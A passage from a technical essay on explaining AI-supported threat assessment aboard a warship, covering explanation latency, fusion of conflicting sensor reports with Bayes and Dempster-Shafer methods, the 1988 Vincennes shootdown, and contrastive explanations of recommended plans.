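The module can also do some of the work before anyone requests an explanation. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, store explanations and reuse one when four conditions hold: the new input resembles the old one, the model gives the same output for both, the model's version has not changed (or a quick check shows that the explanation still fits), and the explanation is accurate enough for the request. In tests modelled on factories, vehicles and patient monitoring, the system could reuse a stored explanation for 72 per cent of requests. The average delay was 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for the best system without storage.

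The quick check uses 15 model runs and catches about 95 per cent of explanations that no longer fit. When Singh and Roy switched it off, responses became less accurate because outdated explanations went undetected. They advise against using the method in rapidly changing settings. It also needs two to four hours of normal traffic before it works well.

An unidentified aircraft is an awkward case for stored explanations because a similarity measure rates an airliner and a military aircraft on the same course as similar, and the captain needs to know which it is. The four conditions also don't check whether an explanation's sources are still reliable. A stored rationale that cites a civil transponder reply could meet all four even though a notice of faked replies has since arrived. For the ship, a fifth condition would be that no new notice affects any source the explanation cites. It would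 be safer to prepare by working out how the assessment would change if a given source became unreliable, so that the result is ready when a notice arrives.

An "anytime" method gives a rough answer early and improves it for as long as time allows. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) lists the main properties: the user can stop the method at any moment and get a valid answer, and the answer improves with time, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A method that must know its time limit in advance does not qualify. Engineers can judge an anytime method by plotting the quality of its answer against time. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) points out that two methods may reach equally good final answers even though one became useful much sooner.

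*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) applies the anytime approach to explanations. Its algorithm lists minimal sets of inputs that are enough by themselves to determine the model's output, and continues while time remains. An input's score is the share of the listed sets that contain it. If the algorithm stops early, the list is incomplete and may not be representative of all such sets.

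On the ship, the module could first show the exact scores for the four sources, then examine the most important one in more detail. However, the display may change while someone is reading it. A captain who has just read that the emissions report was the main reason should not look back and find the transponder reply in its place. The module could avoid this by holding back a new ranking until the difference in scores is larger than the remaining sampling error.

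### A budget for four minutes

Suppose the ship's system takes 20 seconds to produce its assessment and 5 more to explain it, and the captain reads 240 words a minute, a comfortable pace for plain text. A captain under stress may read more slowly.

| Step | 60-word rationale | 400-word rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 20 s | 20 s |
| Explanation | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reading | 15 s | 100 s |
| Left to question, check and decide | 200 s | 115 s |

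At four words a second, the captain could read 20 words in the five seconds spent computing. Once the module meets its time limit, shortening the rationale therefore saves more time than speeding up the algorithm.

The cyber notice widens the difference between the two versions because it arrives after the clock has started and requires a second assessment. If the captain waits for the new assessment and explanation and then reads them, a second round of the short version takes 40 seconds and leaves 160 for the decision. A second round of the long version doesn't fit, since it takes 125 seconds and only 115 remain after the first. Even if the computer does all the new work while the captain is still reading the first explanation, reading the long version twice leaves only 15 seconds for the decision.

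The five seconds are realistic for whole sources, but not on every computer. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) describes a temperature forecaster for an apple storage facility in South Africa that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A prediction took 555 milliseconds after the data reached the computer, compared with the 84 suggested by an earlier simulation. Almost half the delay came from passing messages between programs. Explaining a prediction with a gradient-based version of SHAP added about 195 milliseconds, and the system did this only when it predicted a dangerous temperature.

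One run of that model took 228 milliseconds. Exact scores for four sources require 16 runs, which would take 3.6 seconds in a row. A fifth source would raise this to 7.3 seconds, exceeding the time limit, and filling gaps from 100 past records would take far too long.

### Average and worst-case delay

An explanation module can meet a time limit on average and still miss it in some cases. If 95 explanations out of 100 take one second and the other five take 40 seconds, the average is just under three seconds, but the module misses a five-second limit one time in twenty. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, finds that most authors time their method on a fixed input, model and dataset with specified hardware. Such a test does not show how long the method takes when other programs are competing for the same computer.

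In the experiments by Menadjiev and colleagues, the first explanation after start-up took about 1.6 seconds longer than the rest, so they reported medians. A ship's crew can avoid this predictable delay by running a dummy explanation before using the system on watch.

Overload is more dangerous because it can set in suddenly. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) simulated jobs sharing processors that could handle 20 jobs a second. Once jobs arrived faster than that, the queue grew and the model's inputs went out of date. The error rate on one task rose from 0.4 per cent to 92 per cent, while performance on the other declined gradually. On a warship, jobs would surge when many aircraft or alarms appear at once, which is also when the crew most needs the explanations.

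Explaining only selected cases reduces the computing needed, but less so in a crisis. Tolay tested rules for choosing which alerts to explain. With equal amounts of harmless and hostile traffic, the rules cut computing by 28 to 32 per cent and still covered about 90 per cent of the attacks the detector had missed. The savings were much smaller when most of the traffic was hostile.

A hard deadline should therefore rule out methods that are too slow before anyone compares their other merits. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) reached this conclusion in a study of fraud detection, where the whole system had 200 milliseconds to respond. Rule extraction was too slow for live use regardless of its usefulness score, and the scoring scheme could not account for that. For the ship, the test should measure how long the slowest explanation takes under the heaviest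 load the crew expects, with the radar, the emissions software and the cyber feed all running.

### Explanations that are late or out of date

An explanation that was correct for the data it used can be wrong by the time the captain reads it. For example, if the module started ten seconds before the cyber notice arrived and finished just after, its scores would give the transponder reply more weight than it now deserves.

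Changes to the model cause the same problem. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) warns that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data, and can give outdated information when either changes. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) studies a classifier that keeps learning after giving explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the aircraft would have been classified as military if it had sent no transponder reply". That statement may no longer be true after the classifier is updated. A ship's system could avoid this problem by not updating its models during an encounter.

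New data will keep arriving while the module computes an explanation, so it is better to work from a fixed copy of the data. When the explanation is finished, the module can show it with the time of that copy and any relevant report that has arrived since, then begin the next one. If the module started again with every report, a sensor that reports once a second would stop a five-second calculation from ever finishing.

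How the software should handle an old input depends on what the input measures. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* compared three ways to replace an input past its age limit: keep the last good value, let it fade towards zero, or project its trend forward. For inputs that count events, fading did slightly worse than keeping the last value because it made the model miss real events. The software can project an aircraft's position a few seconds ahead from its heading and speed, but a transponder code has no trend, so the software can only keep the last code and show its age.

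The module will sometimes miss its deadline, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the captain will see when it does. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested a system in which a language model puts the causes of detected problems into words. When the language model's server failed, the system showed a standard template every time. The switch took a few thousandths of a second for some failures, but up to 10.3 seconds when the server did not respond, because the software tried three times and waited three seconds each time. That is more than twice the five seconds allowed for an explanation on the ship. A single three-second attempt would leave two seconds for the template.

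The template should contain only what the module can look up without running the model. For the ship it might read: "Scores not ready. Assessment uses radar track, transponder reply and emissions report. Cyber notice arrived later and is not included." The captain can then see which evidence the system used, though not how much each part counted. A blank space would be worse, since the captain could not tell a slow module from a broken one. Leaving the previous rationale on the screen without its time would be worse still, because the captain would not know that it came before the notice.

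## Combining reports that conflict and showing why they conflict

A timely explanation can still hide disagreement between the reports behind it. On the ship, the radar track and transponder reply suggest an airliner, but the emissions report suggests a military aircraft. Fusion software combines the three reports into one figure, such as "10 per cent military". The captain would see the same figure if all three reports were weak evidence for the same conclusion, or if there were no reports and one in ten aircraft in that area were military.

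### The ship's reports as odds

Bayes' rule is a common way to combine reports and is easiest to follow in odds. The software starts with the odds that an aircraft is military rather than civilian before any report arrives. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each report, which is how many times more probable the report is if the aircraft is military than if it is civilian. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the aircraft is military, and one below 1 lowers them.

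Suppose one military aircraft flies in this area for every four civilian ones, so the starting odds that an aircraft is military are 1:4. The aircraft's course and speed are three times as common among civilian aircraft as among military ones, so the radar track has a ratio of 1/3. The civil transponder code has a ratio of 1/9, and the emissions report, which suggests a military aircraft, has a ratio of 12.

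$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 12 = \frac{1}{9}$$

The final odds are 1:9, or a 10 per cent probability that the aircraft is military.

The cyber notice changes only the transponder's ratio. The original 1/9 could mean that 90 per cent of civilian aircraft send such a code, compared with 10 per cent of military ones. If faking is now so easy that 90 per cent of military aircraft would send it too, the ratio becomes 1 and the reply no longer helps to tell them apart. The odds are then 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent. If only 30 per cent of military aircraft would fake the code, the ratio is 1/3 and the probability is 25 per cent. Nobody on the ship knows the rate of faking, so the display should give the range, 10 to 50 per cent, and the assumption behind each end.

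The notice might also affect the starting odds, because faked replies could mean that hostile aircraft are in the area. If an officer raised the starting odds to 1:2 and gave the transponder reply no weight, the result would be 67 per cent. The explanation should list the change to the starting odds separately from the judgement about the transponder, with the officer's name.

To show how much each report matters, the software can leave out one at a time and repeat the multiplication.

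| Reports used | Before the notice | If the notice makes the transponder worthless |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10% military | 50% military |
| Without the radar track | 25% | 75% |
| Without the transponder reply | 50% | 50% |
| Without the emissions report | 0.9% | 8% |

This table serves as an explanation because it shows the captain that the reports conflict. Removing some raises the probability, and removing another lowers it. The table also shows which report to check in the time left. Before the notice, the low probability depends mainly on the transponder. After the notice, the whole case for "military" depends on the emissions report, so that is the one to check.

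The calculation takes almost no computing time. Because the ratios multiply, each report changes the odds by the same factor whatever the other reports are, so the software does not need to average over combinations as it does for Shapley values. The change in percentage points, however, does depend on the other reports. The radar track divides the odds by three in both columns, but removing it adds 15 percentage points in the first and 25 in the second. A display that gives only the change in percentage points would make the track look more important after the notice than before.

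### When two reports are really one

The multiplication assumes that the reports are independent once the type of aircraft is fixed, meaning that receiving one report doesn't make another more likely. Reports from different domains often meet this condition better than reports from similar sensors, but they can still share a source.

Suppose an ally intercepts the emissions and passes the result directly to the ship. The ally's headquarters also includes it in an intelligence summary, which reaches the ship a minute later. If the software treats the summary as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 12 again, from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57 per cent. If the transponder is already worthless, the odds go from 1:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent. The captain sees two matching reports and a much firmer assessment, although both reports come from the same intercept.

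The software has to remove both copies together to expose the error and show that the result depends on one interception. Removing one report at a time isn't enough, because leaving out only the summary lowers the probability from 57 to 10 per cent and makes the summary look like decisive evidence.

Partial dependence is harder to handle. Two receivers may pick up the signal separately but identify it with the same library of known radars, so an error in the library can make both wrong. Suppose that when the first receiver reports a military radar, the second also reports one 80 per cent of the time if the aircraft is military and 50 per cent of the time if it is civilian. The second report then has a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, instead of 12. Together, the reports multiply the odds that the aircraft is military by about 19, not 144.

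Provenance helps with exact copies. If each fused result lists the detections behind it, as the SAPIENT standard allows, the software can find the shared interception and count it once. It cannot do so if an analyst's summary leaves out its sources or an ally keeps them secret. The explanation can then give both figures, 57 per cent if the reports are independent and 10 per cent if they share a source. The captain can use the gap between them to decide whether it is worth calling the ally to ask.

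### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio for every report, even when nobody knows how far to trust the source. Dempster–Shafer theory allows part of a source's support to remain uncommitted. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013, apparently written in the mid-1980s) illustrates this with software that interprets aerial photographs. In training photographs, a certain texture indicates a building 70 per cent of the time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that those photographs are irrelevant to the present area, the software assigns 0.49 to "building", 0.21 to "other" and 0.30 to "building or other", which represents ignorance. Reducing a source's support in this way is called discounting.

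Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. Each source distributes a total support, or mass, of 1 over sets of hypotheses. The rule multiplies every mass from the first source by every mass from the second and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\, m_2(C)$$

The conflict, *K*, is the total mass of the pairs that have nothing in common, such as "field" from one source and "building" from the other. The rule discards those pairs and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *K* so that they add up to 1. If *K* equals 1, no mass remains to divide, and *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the rule cannot be used.

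The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh showed what can happen when reports conflict almost completely. In Cohen's version of his example, analyst A studies a photograph and gives 0.99 to "field" and 0.01 to "forest". Analyst B has a human informant and gives 0.99 to "building" and 0.01 to "forest". They share only the hypothesis "forest", whose combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains. The result is complete certainty that the object is a forest, which both analysts thought very unlikely.

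The result does not depend on the 0.99 either. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, shows that the rule makes the third hypothesis certain whatever positive values the two sources assign to it. On the ship, if one source were 99 per cent sure of an airliner, another were 99 per cent sure of a fighter, and both left 1 per cent for a drone, the screen would show "drone, 100 per cent".

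Discounting removes the absurd result. If each analyst is 90 per cent reliable, each gives 0.891 to the favoured hypothesis and 0.009 to "forest", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. "Field" now gets 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.089 from combining A's support with B's uncommitted mass, and "building" gets the same from the reverse combination. The conflict is 0.81, so the rule divides by 0.19, and each favoured hypothesis ends with about 0.47. The table adds the two other pairs of reliabilities that Cohen tried.

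| Reliability of A and B | Field | Building | Forest | Uncommitted | Conflict *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

In the second row, a one-percentage-point difference in reliability makes "field" twice as likely as "building". Few people could justify rating a source 99 per cent reliable rather than 98, so an explanation that reported only the 0.66 would mislead.

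Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, defended the rule. If both analysts are perfectly reliable, A has ruled out a building and B has ruled out a field, so only a forest remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when someone assigns a probability of zero. Shafer concluded that the mistake was to treat fallible experts as infallible. Cohen accepts the logic but objects that the theory requires people to fix a source's reliability before they know what it reported. In ordinary reasoning, a sharp disagreement between two trusted analysts is a good reason to doubt at least one of them.

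Other critics object to changing the sources' reliabilities after seeing the conflict. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting must not be used as a repair once the answer looks wrong, and that no theory shows beforehand when to trust Dempster's rule. *DSmT* questions the origin of one defender's 20 per cent discount and notes that sources can conflict without being unreliable.

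Both objections are reasonable, but they have different implications for the display. A navy can measure a sensor's reliability in trials and enter it in advance. A severe conflict should then prompt the crew to look for the faulty assumption, as Cohen proposes, and the software should not silently adjust the figures. In either case, the screen should show *K* beside the result.

Some alternatives to Dempster's rule keep the conflict in the answer. Philippe Smets's version leaves *K* unassigned, on the grounds that the truth may not be on the list of hypotheses. The hybrid rule in *An introduction to DSmT* would give 0.98 to "field or building" in Zadeh's example, which is more sensible than Dempster's certainty in "forest". But on a ship with only two hypotheses, the equivalent answer is "military or civilian", which gives the captain no new information.

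### Evenly balanced evidence and no evidence

A probability of 50 per cent can mean that strong reports cancel out or that there are no useful reports. If strong reports cancel out, something is wrong with at least one of them, so the crew should look for the fault. If there are no useful reports, almost any new observation will help.

Cohen's measure of conflict distinguishes strongly conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. It equals twice the smaller of the support for a hypothesis and the support against it. If the evidence gives 0.47 to each side, the conflict is 0.94. If it gives 0.05 to each side and leaves 0.9 uncommitted, the conflict is only 0.1, even though the sides are still evenly matched.

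Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from Dempster–Shafer theory, builds the distinction into every assessment. An opinion about whether the aircraft is military has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to use when there is no evidence. If *r* is the amount of evidence for "military" and *s* the amount for "civilian", then:

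$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}, \qquad P = b + a\,u$$

Here *b* is belief, *d* disbelief, *u* uncertainty, *a* the base rate and *P* the resulting probability. The 2 is a conventional weight for the starting assumption, and it matters less as evidence accumulates.

| Evidence for military and civilian | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability if base rate is 50% | Probability if base rate is 20% |
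|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 44% |
| 49 and 49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% | 49% |

With a base rate of 50 per cent, the probability is the same in every row and only the uncertainty differs. Subjective logic also has separate rules for independent and dependent sources, but someone has to tell the software which rule applies. The software adds up evidence from independent sources and averages evidence from dependent ones, so a second copy of the same report leaves the opinion unchanged.

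If a notice means a source can't be trusted at all, as the cyber notice may for the transponder, the software moves all of that source's belief and disbelief to uncertainty.

Evidential deep learning applies the same arithmetic inside a neural network. Preece and Cerutti list it among the foundations for systems that combine networks with explicit reasoning. An ordinary classifier produces probabilities that must add up to 1, so it can give a confident label even to an image unlike anything in its training data. An evidential network instead produces an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each label. The formulas above convert these amounts into belief and uncertainty when there are two labels. With more labels, the number of labels replaces the 2 in the formulas. Training rewards evidence for the correct label and penalizes evidence for the wrong ones, so the network should produce little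 evidence for any label when the input is unfamiliar.

In practice, the network may report low uncertainty for an input that its training never covered, because its "evidence" is a number it has learned to produce, not a count of observations. Better training also cannot help with a faked transponder reply that is clear and carries exactly the right code. The network will correctly report low uncertainty about the code, even though the code misidentifies the sender. Doubt about the sender has to come from another source, such as the cyber notice.

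### Five causes of conflict

A conflict score shows the captain that reports disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. If the emissions come from a different aircraft, the combining software should remove the emissions report from this track, which lowers the probability to 0.9 per cent. If the emissions software may have misclassified a weather radar as a military one, the combining software should keep the report but move its ratio closer to 1.

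| Cause | How it might arise on the ship | What the explanation should show |
|---|---|---|
| Different times | The aircraft turned after an earlier radar report | When each source made its observation, and its latest value |
| Different objects | The emissions come from a second aircraft in the same direction | Why the software linked the report to this track, and which other tracks it fits |
| Sensor error | The software mistakes a weather radar for a military one | The sensor's condition, the rejected labels, and whether another sensor confirms the reading |
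| Deception | A military aircraft sends a civil code | Which reports the other side could control, any warning of fakery, and the assessment without those reports |
| Different definitions | One source counts a government transport plane as military and another does not | Each source's original label and what it means by it |

When reports conflict because they describe different objects, the cause is easy to overlook because the error happens early. Preece and Cerutti use a standard model of fusion in which the lower levels detect, identify and locate objects, and a higher level assesses threats and intentions. If the software attaches a report to the wrong object at a lower level, an aircraft can appear to be behaving strangely at the higher level. For example, an emissions receiver may give a direction but no distance, so its report would fit a second aircraft further away on the same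 line equally well. The display should draw that line across the map and show every track it crosses.

Deception needs different treatment from error. Faults occur more or less by chance, so reliability measured in peacetime predicts them fairly well. An enemy chooses which source to corrupt and when, and will probably choose one that people trust. A long record of accurate transponder replies is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy during an attack. One deception can also affect several reports at once, and their agreement is then not independent confirmation.

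Evidence from several domains helps detect deception because some things are harder to fake than others. An aircraft's crew can change its transponder code without changing its speed or the signals from its radar. A conflict between what an aircraft transmits about itself and what other sensors measure is a possible sign of deception, and averaging the reports would hide it. The same conflict can arise when reports about different objects are mistakenly attributed to one, so the explanation should list deception as a possible cause and give the evidence for it.

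Reports may seem to conflict only because their sources use different definitions. If one source reports an aircraft as "military" and another as "not hostile", both can be right. The software should translate the labels into common terms before combining the reports, and keep the original wording for anyone who wants to check.

### Language models and contradictory sources

Sorting conflicts by cause is difficult for software too. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a similar problem, answering questions from web pages that disagree. It uses 458 questions, each with about nine search results. Language specialists labelled each set of results as having no conflict, complementary answers, conflicting opinions or research, outdated information, or misinformation. For example, two pages that name different airports as the world's biggest are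 complementary if one ranks them by land area and the other by passenger numbers. A model should combine complementary answers, present both sides of a real dispute, prefer newer information to old, and ignore false sources.

With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately 59 to 68 per cent of the time. When the prompt included the correct type of conflict, this rose by 24 points on average. When the models had to identify the type first, it rose by only 9 points. They identified the correct type in 53 to 65 per cent of cases. The models did worst on real disputes. With the ordinary prompt, the best model responded appropriately to only 36 per cent of them, often giving one side or strongly favouring it.

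Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the sorting task in October 2026 with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did somewhat better, reaching 70 per cent (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, 2026). They also tested eleven "decision models", which choose among fixed answers without writing text. These scored between 50 and 67 per cent but took less than three-quarters of a second, compared with about two seconds for Gemini. The researchers also had a decision model answer first and sent its least certain quarter of cases to Gemini. For eight of the eleven, this gave accuracy statistically tied with Gemini's, at about a third of the cost or less. A ship could use the same arrangement to save time.

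Khatri and colleagues also report two findings that are less encouraging for the ship. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' answers, although dates often distinguish an outdated source from a false one. Ordinary code should therefore compare the times of the cyber notice and the transponder reply before any model processes them. False sources were also the hardest type to recognize, though only four of the 406 test questions naturally contained one. When the researchers planted a false source among sources that agreed, the decision models identified the problem less reliably than the language model did. The decision models' probabilities still shifted, so a display that shows only the top answer would omit a useful warning.

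Even when a model's sources conflict, its answer may not mention the conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) note in *ConflictScore* that common accuracy measures treat a claim as supported if any source supports it, even when another contradicts it. Their measure splits an answer into single claims and checks each against every source separately. It correctly identified whether the sources conflicted for 93 per cent of 2,293 test claims. When three models answered 100 questions on which the sources clearly disagreed, about half the claims in their answers had sources both for and against them. Asking for a balanced answer barely helped. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share fell from 51 to 50 per cent. The same check would work on a rationale for the captain, comparing every sentence with every report and flagging any that a report contradicts.

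Language models can also count one source twice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each with an invented source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's. Repeating the claim shifted preferences by about 30 points, nearly as much as when two different users each made it (34 points). The shift was only 6 points when one copy of the claim named both users as its sources, which suggests the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

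Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Training one small model further and telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so newer ones may do better. For the ship, removing duplicate reports before they reach a language model would still be safer.

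### The *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The crew of the *Vincennes* met several of these causes of conflict within seven minutes. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), drew on the ship's data tapes. Its account of what the Aegis combat system showed differs from that of Kahn and colleagues. Aegis's measurements were accurate and fitted an airliner, but the system did not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying them was "still a matter for human judgment". A crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14", a type of fighter, on the large screen.

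| | Recorded data | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, which civil aircraft use and military ones can, with code 6760 throughout | A Mode II code as well, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending in the last minute |
| Speed when the ship fired | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Off the normal civilian route |

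The first public account followed the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe described the aircraft as fast, diving and outside its air corridor.

The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that queried transponders did not follow the airliner and kept monitoring the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals farther than normal, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The main system, which links each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. The investigators could not confirm which aircraft had sent the code.

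The disagreement about the route was partly about how to define it. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the ship's display showed it as a single line, and the captain, Will Rogers, had seen airliners keep close to the centre. So the aircraft looked out of place even though it was well inside the airway's official width.

Fear of deception weakened the evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes followed civilian routes, so a Mode III reply gave little reassurance. Its likelihood ratio, as in the ship example, was closer to 1 than it would have been in peacetime.

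The altitude reports are the hardest to explain. The console of the operator who gave most of them would have shown the aircraft climbing. The investigators suggested that he misread the display or that others mistook his distance figures for altitude. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Three other crew members supported him, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached the conclusion independently, so the four reports may have been no stronger as evidence than one. Some crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the investigators traced one such memory to the aircraft's fall, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

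The captain's reasons for firing also overlapped. Of the sixteen listed by the investigation, four describe the aircraft's course: it was heading towards the ship, it stayed on a constant bearing, it seemed to veer towards another US ship, and it appeared to be moving into an attack position. Other reasons did little to show which of the two hypotheses was right. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but its pilot was busy with take-off and was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. The ships detected no radar from it, which was consistent with an F-14 with its radar off but also with this airliner, whose weather radar none of them picked up.

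Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat, during a gun battle with small boats. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. On the *Vincennes*, the officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him, and the large screen could not show altitude.

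It is uncertain whether a clearer display would have saved the airliner, and the official documents conflict. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either error was decisive, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an approaching "unidentified assumed hostile" that did not answer.

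Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a study of how to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These changes would make the measurements easier to see, but they would not show that the F-14 label began with a brief reading on a separate device, which the main system had never matched to the aircraft. A line beside the label could have given Rogers that information: "F-14: from one brief Mode II reading, not in track record. Track record: Mode III only, climbing."

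## Explaining a recommended plan or setting out evidence without one

After seeing how far the reports conflict, the captain still has to decide how to respond. Software can either recommend a course of action and explain the choice, or set out the evidence for and against each hypothesis about the aircraft without recommending anything. The US Air Force has been testing the first kind since 2025. Some researchers argue that people decide better with the second kind, and a few experiments have compared the two.

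### A radio warning or an escort

Suppose the ship's system compares two responses that don't use force. The ship could radio the aircraft and ask it to identify itself and turn away, or ask a patrol aircraft to fly alongside it and take a look. The system scores each response from 0 to 10 on three criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Criterion | Weight | Radio warning | Escort | Effect on the radio warning's lead |
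|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a first result | 0.4 | 9 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Information about the aircraft | 0.4 | 4 | 9 | −2.0 |
| Low risk of alarming its crew | 0.2 | 8 | 5 | +0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 6.8 | 6.2 | +0.6 |

The last column gives a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this plan and not that one?" If the software explained only the radio warning, it would list speed first, because speed contributes 3.6 of the 6.8 points. But when the radio warning is compared with the escort, its advantage in speed exactly cancels its disadvantage in information, so its whole lead comes from the lower risk of alarming an airliner's crew. The captain learns more from this comparison than from a list of the radio warning's merits.

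The module has to compare the plan with the alternative the captain has in mind. A comparison with the escort doesn't help a captain who is thinking of turning the ship away, so the display should let the captain choose the alternative. It should also show the weights, because they express someone's priorities, which no sensor can measure. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews five kinds of decision support and finds that none helps people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected.

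The scores depend on assumptions, for example that someone on the aircraft will hear the radio call. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption or weight at a time.

| Change | Radio warning | Escort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| The aircraft's crew is probably not listening (information score for the radio warning falls from 4 to 2) | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| The patrol is already close (speed score for the escort rises from 4 to 6) | 6.8 | 7.0 |
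| The captain moves 0.1 of the weight from speed to information | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Each of these changes is plausible and would reverse the ranking. The first probably happened with the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. A captain who has just read the cyber notice might well want to give information more weight. The rationale should therefore include the change most likely to reverse the ranking: "Radio warning first, by a small margin. Escort first if the aircraft is unlikely to answer." If the totals had been 8 and 3, the captain could safely do without the second sentence.

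The captain could also do both, since a radio call does not delay the patrol. The software will propose this only if someone has put the combination on its list of options, and an explanation of the ranking will not show that it is missing.

### Correcting one mistaken belief

People sometimes reject a good plan because they are wrong about a single fact. Suppose the captain believes that the patrol is two minutes away, which would give the escort a speed score of 8 and a total of 7.8. The software recommends the radio warning because a newer position report puts the patrol nine minutes away. Telling the captain the correct time would settle the disagreement, whereas repeating the merits of the radio warning would not, because the captain already accepts them.

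Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2017 and called it model reconciliation. The planner's model contains the facts, the possible actions, and each action's effects and costs. A second model estimates what the user believes about the same things. The software works out which plan would be best if the user's beliefs were true. If that plan differs from its own recommendation, it tries corrections to the second model, first one at a time, then two at a time, and so on, until the recommended plan comes out best. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that produces this result. The captain may also be wrong about how much fuel the patrol has, but the software can leave that out if it does not affect the choice.

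The main difficulty is knowing what the captain believes. The software can estimate this fairly well from what it has displayed, but it has no record of what the captain overlooked or heard from another officer. The smallest correction may also stop working later if the captain learns another fact that changes the ranking back. The planner is sometimes wrong too. If the captain has just spoken to the patrol's pilot, the officers need a way to correct the planner's position report.

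### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force tests planning software in two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams watch military staff solve simulated problems, then write tools to help them and revise the tools as the staff try them out. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), each event covers one part of a scheme that divides command and control into 52 choices.

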